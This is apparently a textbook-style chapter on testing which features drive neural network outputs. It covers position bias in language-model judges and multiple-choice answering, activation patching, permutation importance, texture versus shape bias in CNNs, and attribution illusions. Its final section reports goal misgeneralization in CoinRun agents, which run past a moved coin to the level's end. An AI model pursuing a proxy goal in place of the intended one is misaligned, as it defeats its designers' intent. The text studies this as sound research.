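If the difference is 1.4 with X first and 0.6 with Y first, the slot bias is 1.0 and the content effect is 0.4. The model picks slot 1 both times, so its answer changes from X to Y even though the content effect slightly favors X. The answer changes with the order whenever the slot bias is larger than the content effect.

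A researcher who always put X first would see only the 1.4 and might attribute all of it to content.

The content effect includes everything that moves with the answer, such as its length and style. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) had 50 language models judge pairs of answers from a set of LLMBar questions in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges agreed with people 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders lowered agreement to 45.6%, because the position bias had partly masked a bias towards longer answers.

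### When a slot helps one answer more than another

The derivation assumes that a slot gives every answer the same bonus. If the bonus depends on the answer, content and slot interact, and the formulas give only averages.

Suppose X scores 1.4 in slot 1 and −0.6 in slot 2, while Y scores 0 in both. The two differences are again 1.4 and 0.6, so the formula gives the same slot bias of 1.0. But that is an average, because moving from slot 2 to slot 1 raises X's score by 2.0 and leaves Y's unchanged. The content effect of 0.4 is also an average, because X scores 1.4 more than Y in slot 1 and 0.6 less in slot 2.

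Two orders of a single pair can't reveal an interaction, because two measurements are just enough to calculate two unknowns. Four options rotated through four slots give 12 independent score differences. The simple sum has six unknowns (three content differences and three slot differences), which leaves six measurements to test whether it fits. A researcher can also estimate the slot bias separately for each question. If the slot bonuses are fixed, the estimates should agree.

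### How strong is the bias in language models?

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They put every correct answer under A, then B, then C, then D, and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy.

| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap when told to think step by step |
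|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but their results for direct answers support this only loosely, since the gap for Qwen3-235B is almost twice that for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning before answering reduces the bias more consistently, and Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune. The bias also depends on the prompt. Adding five worked examples raised the gap for Qwen3-1.7B to 56.9 points, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when told to think step by step.

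A model can have a small accuracy gap and still have a large slot bias. If its content scores strongly favour the right answer, even a large bonus for another slot won't change its choice. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) provides evidence for this. Park and Lee rotated the options through every slot for 41 models on 12 benchmarks and recorded the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen answer changed. More accurate models had lower flip rates, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. The smaller gaps in more accurate models may therefore come partly from clearer content preferences rather than weaker slot preferences.

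Ok and colleagues also show that a common measure of bias, how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters, combines two quantities. If an answer doesn't change as the options rotate, it lands on each letter exactly once. Only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven, so

unevenness over all questions = flip rate × unevenness among the questions that flip

A model that flips on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 0.05 gets the same overall value, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 0.20. Order mildly influences many of the first model's answers and strongly influences a few of the second's.

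One correction estimates the model's general preference for each letter and divides it out. On benchmarks with at least three options, this reduced the accuracy gap between letters from 16.7 to 9.6 points but hardly changed the flip rate. If each letter had a fixed bonus, removing it exactly would have stopped the flips. The remaining flips suggest that the bonus varies between questions, but an imprecise estimate could also leave some flips, and the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

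The other correction multiplies the probability each answer gets in one order by the probability it gets in the reverse order. It reduced the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. It cancels a fixed slot bias completely when there are two options, but with four, reversing the order only swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. Consistency also improved more than accuracy, which rose by 2.8 points while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points.

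Rotating the options changes both the letter and the position of each answer. To separate the effects of the two, a researcher has to change the labels while keeping the order. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with legal questions, showing models the options without the question. New labels changed the strength of a Claude Sonnet model's bias towards the last position but did not remove it. The bias measured 0.415, 0.477 and 0.310 in different versions. On these items, position mattered more than the label.

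The same paper tests whether content matters at all. If a model ignores content, its accuracy when the correct answer is in a given slot equals the rate at which it picks that slot. Those rates add up to 1, so the accuracies should too. For the model Nova Pro, the accuracies added up to 1.085, an average of 27.1% across the four slots, which was not clearly different from the 25% expected by chance. Nova Pro had a slot preference but showed no clear sign of using the content.

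### What happens inside a biased judge?

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, combined order swaps with recordings of internal activity. Four language models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, judged 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred in 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs, depending on the judge.

Some of those changes could have come from randomness in the judge rather than from the order, so the researchers repeated 100 of the comparisons in the same order. No judge's verdicts changed, whereas swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts per judge.

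They then trained probes on activity recorded just before the judge's first verdict, to predict whether that verdict would change if the two answers were swapped. The probes scored an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. They did better than a predictor based on the judge's stated confidence, the gap between its two logits, the lengths of the answers and its initial choice. So the activity contains information about how sensitive a verdict is to order, but Shaik and colleagues don't claim that this information causes the verdict to change. Their measure also can't distinguish a general preference for one slot from an interaction between order and a particular pair of answers.

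To test what causes position bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram ablated attention heads in 41 judges. Removing the heads ranked highest for the bias reduced their measure of it by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the result wasn't specific to the inputs used to find them. But roughly half of the bias remained, so these heads are not its only source.

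They also ranked components in two ways, by removing each one and by direct logit attribution, which estimates a component's importance from what it adds directly to the output. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 because 82% of the biased effect passed through later components. The component with the highest attribution may therefore not be the one whose removal matters most.

### Swapping activity between mazes

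Activation patching makes the swap inside the network, using activity from a second input, called the donor. Researchers studying the Heist agent swapped one target for another in the maze and recorded the network's activity. In patching, researchers instead change the activity and record the agent's behaviour.

The donor prompt has to differ from the original prompt in the feature being swapped. For multiple-choice questions, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) requires that the model answers both prompts correctly and that the correct answers are different. If the answers were the same, swapping the activity would leave the output unchanged whether or not that activity mattered.

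In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used patching on an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

The researchers first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, a state with alternatives where the paths to the cheese and to the corner divide. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of the mazes. A model based on three distances, including the distance from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. How strongly the cheese attracts the agent therefore seems to depend on where the cheese is, which is another interaction.

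About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. By looking at the activations with the cheese in different places, Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels whose activity seemed to track its location. Visual inspection couldn't show whether the agent used that information, or whether the channels also carried other information about the maze. They therefore replaced the activity in all 11 channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed. They did this in two ways:

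- In the test swap, the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze. If the channels guide the agent by tracking the cheese, it should act as though the cheese had moved.
- In the control swap, the cheese was in the same place in the donor maze. If the channels matter only through the cheese's location, the agent's action should stay the same.

The control is necessary because the two mazes also differ in their walls. The test swap brings in activity from a different maze as well as a new cheese location, and either could change the action. The control swap also brings in activity from a different maze but keeps the cheese location the same.

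Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40% of test swaps and 11% of control swaps. If the 200 results are independent, the margins of error are about ±7 and ±4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The location of the cheese accounts for roughly 29 points, assuming the other differences between mazes disturb both swaps equally. The channels also seem to affect behaviour in other ways, since 11% of control swaps changed the action. Taking the donor activity from the same maze with the cheese moved would be a cleaner test, because the walls would match.

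A useful comparison for the 40% is how often the action changes when the researcher moves the cheese itself. It shouldn't be compared with 100%, because the best action at the decision square is the same for the old and new locations if they are down the same corridor.

Another experiment suggests that the 11 channels don't account for the full effect of the cheese. In mazes without cheese, the researchers set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value, which often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. They scored success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited that one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese at the chosen square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese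 too. The edits also worked less well far from the route to the top-right corner, which suggests that the agent's other goal still influenced it.

### What each outcome implies

| Output after the test swap | Output after the control swap | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the feature's new value | Unchanged | The feature drives the output on these inputs. This supports model bias if the rest of the input favoured another output and swapping other features has less effect. |
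| Follows the rest of the input | Unchanged | The swapped activity doesn't determine the output. The network may not use the feature here, or may have another copy of it. |
| Follows both, either by landing in between or by following the feature on some inputs and the rest on others | Unchanged | Both matter. Separate results for different kinds of input can show where each one prevails. |
| Changes | Changes about as often | The swap disturbs something other than the feature, so the researcher can't attribute the change to the feature. |

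The maze results fit the third row best, but they also show some of the disturbance described in the fourth. They support the existence claim that the cheese channels influence the agent's choices at decision squares. To show that these channels dominate, the researchers would also have to swap other groups of channels and find smaller effects.

A same-value swap is one of several controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) also replaced activity with itself, which should change nothing unless the code has an error. Another control added random changes of the same size as the swap, to show how much any change that large affects the output. The researchers chose where to intervene using 128 questions and tested the effect on 512 others. They also swapped in both directions and required the effect to have the expected sign each time.

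### Swapping letters and answers inside a language model

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) used patching to separate an answer's content from its letter. It studied Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions and 100 simple questions about the colour of an object. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swapped between prompts asking for correct options and prompts asking for incorrect ones, so its swaps don't test option order.

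The researchers first trained probes to identify the correct option, then reassigned the letters without changing the order of the answers. Just after the last option, probes in the middle layers still identified the position of the correct answer but not its new letter. Near the point where the model gives its answer, the reverse was true. They conclude that the models first choose an answer and then find its letter.

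The patching experiments used a second version of each prompt, in which either the correct letter or the correct text had moved to another option. Each patch copied activity from the end of an option in the original prompt into the second version, matching the options either by text or by letter. Some patches replaced all the activity at that point, while others changed only its value along one direction, which a probe had learned for separating correct options from incorrect ones. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the original answer's logit, and 1 means it fully restored the logit.

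| Model | What moved | What the patch replaced | Options matched by text | Options matched by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letter | One direction | −0.01 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letter | All activity | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Text | One direction | −0.28 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Text | All activity | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | One direction | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | All activity | 0.76 | 0.72 |
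| Qwen3-8B | Text | One direction | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | All activity | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the single direction is tied to the letter, because patching it works only when the options match by letter. A simpler explanation may be that the direction tracks whether an option is correct, and that changing it can change the answer. An option with the same text is correct in both prompts or incorrect in both, so matching by text replaces the value for "correct" with a similar value. Like a control swap, this should have little effect. Matching by letter is the better test because it gives an incorrect option the value for "correct".

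Replacing all the activity gave less consistent results. When the text had moved, matching by text worked much better in Llama, while matching by letter worked better in Qwen. The two models may store information about an option differently, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

The researchers also patched the directions that their probes had used to identify the correct option among all four. Just after the last option, patching had almost no effect, even though the correct option was easy to read from the middle layers there. This matches the second row of the table of outcomes, because the information was present but changing it along those directions did not determine the answer. At the final token before the answer, patching had a strong effect, sometimes with scores above 1.

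Wong and colleagues did not measure position bias. If their two-stage account is right, a preference for a slot could arise while the model compares the answers, and a preference for a letter when it converts its choice into a letter. A researcher could test this by patching each stage separately on questions where the model's choice changes with the order of the answers, using donor prompts that differ only in that order or only in the answers' letters.

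## When does a swap test mislead?

Swapping a feature creates a new input or a new pattern of activity, and the result depends partly on how the researcher built that input or pattern. Even with a control swap, the test can give a clear result that doesn't describe the network's ordinary behaviour.

### Swaps that create impossible inputs

Permutation importance is an old swap test for the inputs of a prediction model. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the examples, leaves the other features in place, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

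importance of feature *j* = average of [ error after shuffling *j* − error before ]

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling a feature's values can give very misleading results when features are correlated, because it separates values that belong together. If a medical model takes sex and pregnancy status as inputs, shuffling pregnancy status will create pregnant men. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates.

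They demonstrated the problem with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that had a correlation of 0.9. The output was *x*₁ plus a little noise, so *x*₂ was irrelevant. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 200 examples. Close to those examples, its predictions followed *x*₁. But almost no examples combined a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₂. For such inputs, some trees relied on *x*₁ and others on *x*₂, since either feature predicts well when the two agree. Shuffling *x*₂ moved many test inputs into this region, which made *x*₂ look important.

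Neural networks had a similar problem because their predictions in the empty region varied widely from one trained network to another, and that variation also counts as importance. In a larger simulation with ten features, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same true weight, and often above one with a weight 20% larger. Linear models kept the right order because their weights are the same everywhere.

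The remedy is to swap only between similar inputs. Suppose two yes/no features are each present in half the inputs and agree on 90% of them. Shuffling one freely makes them disagree on 50% of inputs, five times as often as before. If the researcher shuffles it only among inputs with the same value of the other feature, the two features still disagree on 10%.

But the restriction weakens the test. A free shuffle changes the feature on half the inputs, while a restricted one changes it on only 18%. In a linear network, the average squared change in the output falls by the same proportion, to 36% of what it was. A feature can therefore look unimportant just because another one nearly duplicates it. If two features always agree, no restricted swap changes anything. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing correlated features together.

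Another remedy is to shuffle the feature, train a new model, and see how much accuracy drops. When Hooker and Mentch did this with data on bicycle rentals, temperature went from important to quite unimportant. But a new model can learn to do without a feature that the original relied on, so retraining reveals more about the data than about the original network. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted tests and reports that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

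The random forest does respond to *x*₂ in the empty region, so the existence claim is true even though the test extrapolates. But it would be a mistake to infer that *x*₂ matters on ordinary inputs. The same applies to swaps inside a network, such as those that pushed the Heist agent's activity beyond its normal range. Matching the donor to the original input in everything except the feature reduces the risk.

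### Texture against shape

Some swap tests set two features against each other to see which one the network follows. The result depends on how strongly each feature appears in the test.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across a whole picture. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The measure was

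shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22.1%. All four had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise either cue alone, but the cues may still differ in strength when combined.

The texture covered the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022) changed the pictures and retested a ResNet-50 without retraining it (*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*).

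| Test pictures | Shape bias | Share classified by either shape or texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Object on a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Object on a white background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Object on a white background, at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| Object on a white background, at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Removing the textured background turned a texture bias into a shape bias. Shrinking the object increased the shape bias further, because its area falls faster than the length of its outline. But a white background also makes the outline clearer, so the 66.3% figure isn't neutral either. The percentages leave out pictures that the network put in neither category, which were more than half of all pictures in the last row.

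Wolff and Wolff also trained networks on simple artificial pictures. Those networks preferred whichever features covered more pixels, and exchanging the large and small features reversed the preference. When size was controlled, the networks had no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

The "texture" in a swap test may not be only texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which it carries outlines of the object it was taken from, so a network that follows it may be responding to shape.

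### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the parts of an object. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale.

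Twenty people and twelve networks took the test, which used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
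| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance. They also suggest that the earlier experiment biased people towards shape, because participants answered by clicking on silhouettes. In their own experiment, participants chose from written names.

But the cues in this experiment weren't weakened equally. By the researchers' image measures, 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Texture might have mattered more if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. The measures for shape and texture aren't on a common scale, so nobody can correct for this exactly. Comparisons within a column are safer, since they involve the same kind of damage. A ResNet-50 had also classified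 most of the pictures with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

Both experiments can be right. Suppose an object's texture adds 3 to the score for its category and its shape adds 2, while all other categories score 0. When the cues conflict, the texture's category scores 3 and the shape's scores 2, so the network always chooses the texture's category and its shape bias is 0%. When the researcher removes the texture, the correct category still scores 2 and the others 0, so the network loses no accuracy. Conflicting cues therefore show which cue dominates, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws the same distinction.

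Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the claim that networks are biased toward texture. He objects that suppression leaves traces of both cues. He trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, using 28-by-28-pixel pictures in which either cue was enough. When he swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed texture, even though the background was plain. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* adds that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments rather than an object's overall structure, which fits the large effect of local shape in the table.

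Kayyam's conflict test avoids the textured background, but his texture-only pictures were entirely filled with texture, which brings back the difference in area. Results from such small networks may not apply to networks trained on photographs. He attributes the bias to the architecture of CNNs, yet texture alone also beat shape alone in his networks without convolutional layers. Geirhos and colleagues had raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81% by training it on pictures with misleading textures, so architecture alone doesn't determine the preference. Kayyam replies that such training changes the network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact.

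Researchers can correct for unequal cues by varying their strength and reporting where the network's choice switches. Wolff and Wolff did part of this by gradually fading in the textured background, and the preference for texture rose in proportion. Researchers can also match the cues beforehand by an outside standard, such as area or how easily people recognise each one alone. Matching them by the network's own accuracy is riskier, because it can cancel the preference the test is meant to measure.

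### Conspicuous watermarks

A conspicuous feature can also make attribution methods misleading. These methods score how important each pixel is to a network's answer, and researchers might use the scores to choose which feature to swap, or use them instead of swapping.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images, so it helped predict the answer. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared. They then tested each network on all three kinds of data. The table gives the AUROC scores.

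| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had learned to use the watermark as a clue, since they did much worse when it no longer predicted the answer. But five popular attribution methods gave the watermark high importance in all three kinds of network. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they gave that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%.

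The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the network. When the researchers encoded bright pixels as smaller numbers instead of larger ones, the watermark received much less importance, even though the pictures contained the same information. A second study, which changed the lightness of whole pictures, supported the same conclusion.

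A high importance score can be correct even when the watermark doesn't help predict the answer, because the watermark can still affect the network's output. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may have to detect them to recognize the animal underneath, and a network trained without watermarks may be disrupted by one, as the last row suggests. Testing the networks on data where the watermark no longer matched the animal revealed the difference that the attribution scores largely failed to show.

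### Learned directions that do more than the whole state

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a form of activation patching that swaps only the activity along one direction. It trains the direction so that the swap produces the donor's answer. Researchers often take a larger effect as stronger evidence that the direction carries the feature.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, challenge that inference. Let Δ be the difference between the donor's activity and the original activity, and let *w* be the output's sensitivity to each part of the activity. For small changes, swapping along a direction *d* of length 1 gives

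effect along *d* ≈ (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

The first factor measures how much the output responds to that direction, and the second how far the activity differs along it. Adding up the effects over a full set of perpendicular directions gives *w*·Δ, the effect of copying everything. This is whole-state patching. So

effect of the whole = effect of the part + effect of the rest

A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole if and only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

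In their two-dimensional example, the activity differs only along the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both coordinates, so *w* = (1, 1). The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and *w*.

| What the researcher copies | Change in activity | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The part along the best direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
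| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same activity along the second coordinate, but copying only the part along the best direction changes that activity by 0.354. Copying the rest as well would have cancelled the change, so the extra effect comes from leaving the rest out, not from isolating the feature better.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported what seemed to be such an excess. Swapping a learned sentiment direction at every position in a layer of the language model Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%, while whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code from three starting points and got an average of 114.7%, which isn't reliably above 100% because its 95% interval runs from 85.0% to 137.4%.

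Their broader results are much stronger evidence. They trained DAS on the last activity before the output, using 14 language models and 90 tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The typical effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed the objective to matching the whole-state effect and started from the same initial directions, DAS typically came within about 3% of that effect. The network hadn't changed, so most of the excess came from the objective.

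If the donor differs in two features with opposite effects, swapping only a direction that isolates one of them should legitimately have a larger effect than the full swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The direction still had the larger effect in all 84 combinations of model and task, so a second feature was not the general explanation.

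### Dormant pathways

In the same two-dimensional example, suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate, so *w* = (0, 1). Whole-state patching then has no effect, because the inputs differ only along the first coordinate. But swapping along the direction halfway between the two coordinates has an effect of 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify this with an illusion described by Makelov and colleagues in 2024. The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't vary with the input. The swap uses variation in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

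Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still reveal real causal structure latent in the network. The two sides partly disagree about what the experiment should establish. Activating a dormant pathway is evidence that the network can respond to a direction, but the effect is misleading about what normally drives the output, because the pathway doesn't vary on these inputs.

The size of the effect doesn't settle the dispute either. In the name-completion task, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recount, Makelov and colleagues tested two directions, and copying either one reduced the gap between the two names' logits more than copying the whole state at the same point. Their illusory direction reduced the gap by 46.7%, while copying the whole state slightly increased it. The direction they considered faithful to the model's computation reduced the gap by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole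 state.

### Using the whole state as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, and reporting the learned direction's effect as a multiple of that. If the ratio is clearly above 1, the excess is not additional evidence about the network. If patching the whole state has no clear effect but patching the learned direction does, the result doesn't show that the network uses that place.

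The comparison matters inside the network, not only near the output. In six smaller models, DAS significantly exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. It also moved the output at 4,300 locations where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of those effects were small. Much of the excess disappeared when the researchers held the models' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that the learned directions often work by making later layers attend to positions that would otherwise get little attention.

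Whole-state patching copies everything that differs between the two inputs, so it can't show which feature caused the effect. A direction can also match the effect of patching the whole state and still represent the wrong feature. And if the network spreads a feature over several places, patching any one of them may understate its importance. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measure what a place adds when they patch it together with another, but this misses effects that depend on three or more places.

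A swap test can make one feature appear to dominate another only because the researcher found their directions by different methods. In most of the tasks, the average difference between two groups of activations gave roughly the same effect as whole-state patching, while DAS usually gave a larger one. A feature tested with DAS may therefore appear to dominate one tested with an average difference.

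## What if the training data were skewed too?

Researchers study a network on one sample of inputs, but the network learned from another. If the training data was skewed, the network may have learned to give one feature extra weight, which would be a real bias in the network.

Suppose an agent learns a game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin may always lie beside a wall, or coins and walls may appear independently. The levels on which researchers later study the agent may also follow either pattern.

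| Coin and wall in training | Coin and wall in the analysis sample | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | If one feature dominates, the network probably gives it more weight. |
| Independent | Always together | The agent may have learned to seek the coin, but the researcher can't tell and may credit the wall. |
| Always together | Always together | An agent that learned to seek the wall looks just like one that learned to seek the coin. |
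| Always together | Independent | The coin and the wall come apart, so a learned preference for the wall becomes visible. |

Researchers often take training and test inputs from the same source, so both samples can easily have the same skew. The network then performs well even on inputs it wasn't trained on, which hides the problem.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin. The game generates each level at random, but the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall.

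A 2020 interpretability study examined a network that had trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and failed about 1 level in 200. At each step, the network outputs a probability for each action and a value, which estimates its chance of eventually getting the coin. The researchers looked for the features in a hidden layer that contributed most to the value, and named them after the image patches that activated them most. They found features for buzzsaws, enemies and coins. The coin feature usually raised the value, as expected in an agent that seeks coins.

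The researchers tested some of these features by editing the network. After they removed the buzzsaw feature, buzzsaws ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%. They also removed the feature for enemies moving left, but their evidence about the coin came from attribution and examples.

The researchers also noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. Training constrains only the total, so all three solutions work equally well. But if a coin appeared without a wall, the value would rise by 1, 3 or 0 points, depending on the solution.

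### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

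An accompanying post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), reports that the network from the 2020 study was also tested. That network ignored the coin too, unless it happened to run into it. The earlier researchers had studied the network on levels with the same skew as its training data, where this behaviour was invisible.

The agent could have been seeking the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

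The value output, by contrast, was much higher at the end of the level across 950 images from different stages of the levels, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, it was highest just before the agent passed through. Because the value output favoured the wall while the same network's action output favoured moving right, a researcher who studied only the value would have named the wrong goal for the agent's actions.

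An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so its success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, a company paper presenting its own remedy, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A policy that chose at random among three rightward moves got it 55.50% of the time, so the standard agent's success rate is weak evidence that it seeks the coin. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

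An invisible coin gives a better baseline, because the agent keeps its skills and only the coin's appearance changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) ran this test on agents from ten separate training runs and found nearly identical rewards with and without a visible coin. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than their own invisible-coin baseline predicted. The coin may have slightly influenced the agent, but it was not the main influence.

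### Was the coin feature real?

The moved coin doesn't show that the 2020 researchers were wrong to find a coin feature. A network can detect coins without seeking them, and the feature did respond to coins on ordinary levels.

jbkjr and Langosco repeated the feature analysis on levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer raised the value. No feature responded to coins alone, although several had top examples that combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

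Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the 2020 study, agreed in a comment on their post that the agent was heading for the end of the level. But he pointed out that they had used the new levels both to choose the features and to measure their effects. The original coin feature might still have affected the value, but too weakly for the method to select it. It might also have been less active on the new levels, or equally active but less important to later layers. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on the new ones would help distinguish these explanations. The game version also differed slightly from the one the 2020 network had trained on.

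Hilton also warned that top-activating examples may nearly all contain coins even if the feature gives coins only a small weight. Suppose a wall adds 10 to a feature's activity and a coin adds 1. Images with both score 11 and images with only a wall score 10, so if enough images have both, every top example will contain a coin, even though the coin contributes only one eleventh of the activity. Hilton thought something similar had happened in the 2020 study, where the top examples for one feature all showed buzzsaws although the feature often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

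### How much variety does training need?

A few exceptions in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

The same 2% would barely change an average over an analysis sample. If an agent always gets the coin on ordinary levels and gets it 59% of the time on the other 2%, its overall success rate is still about 99%.

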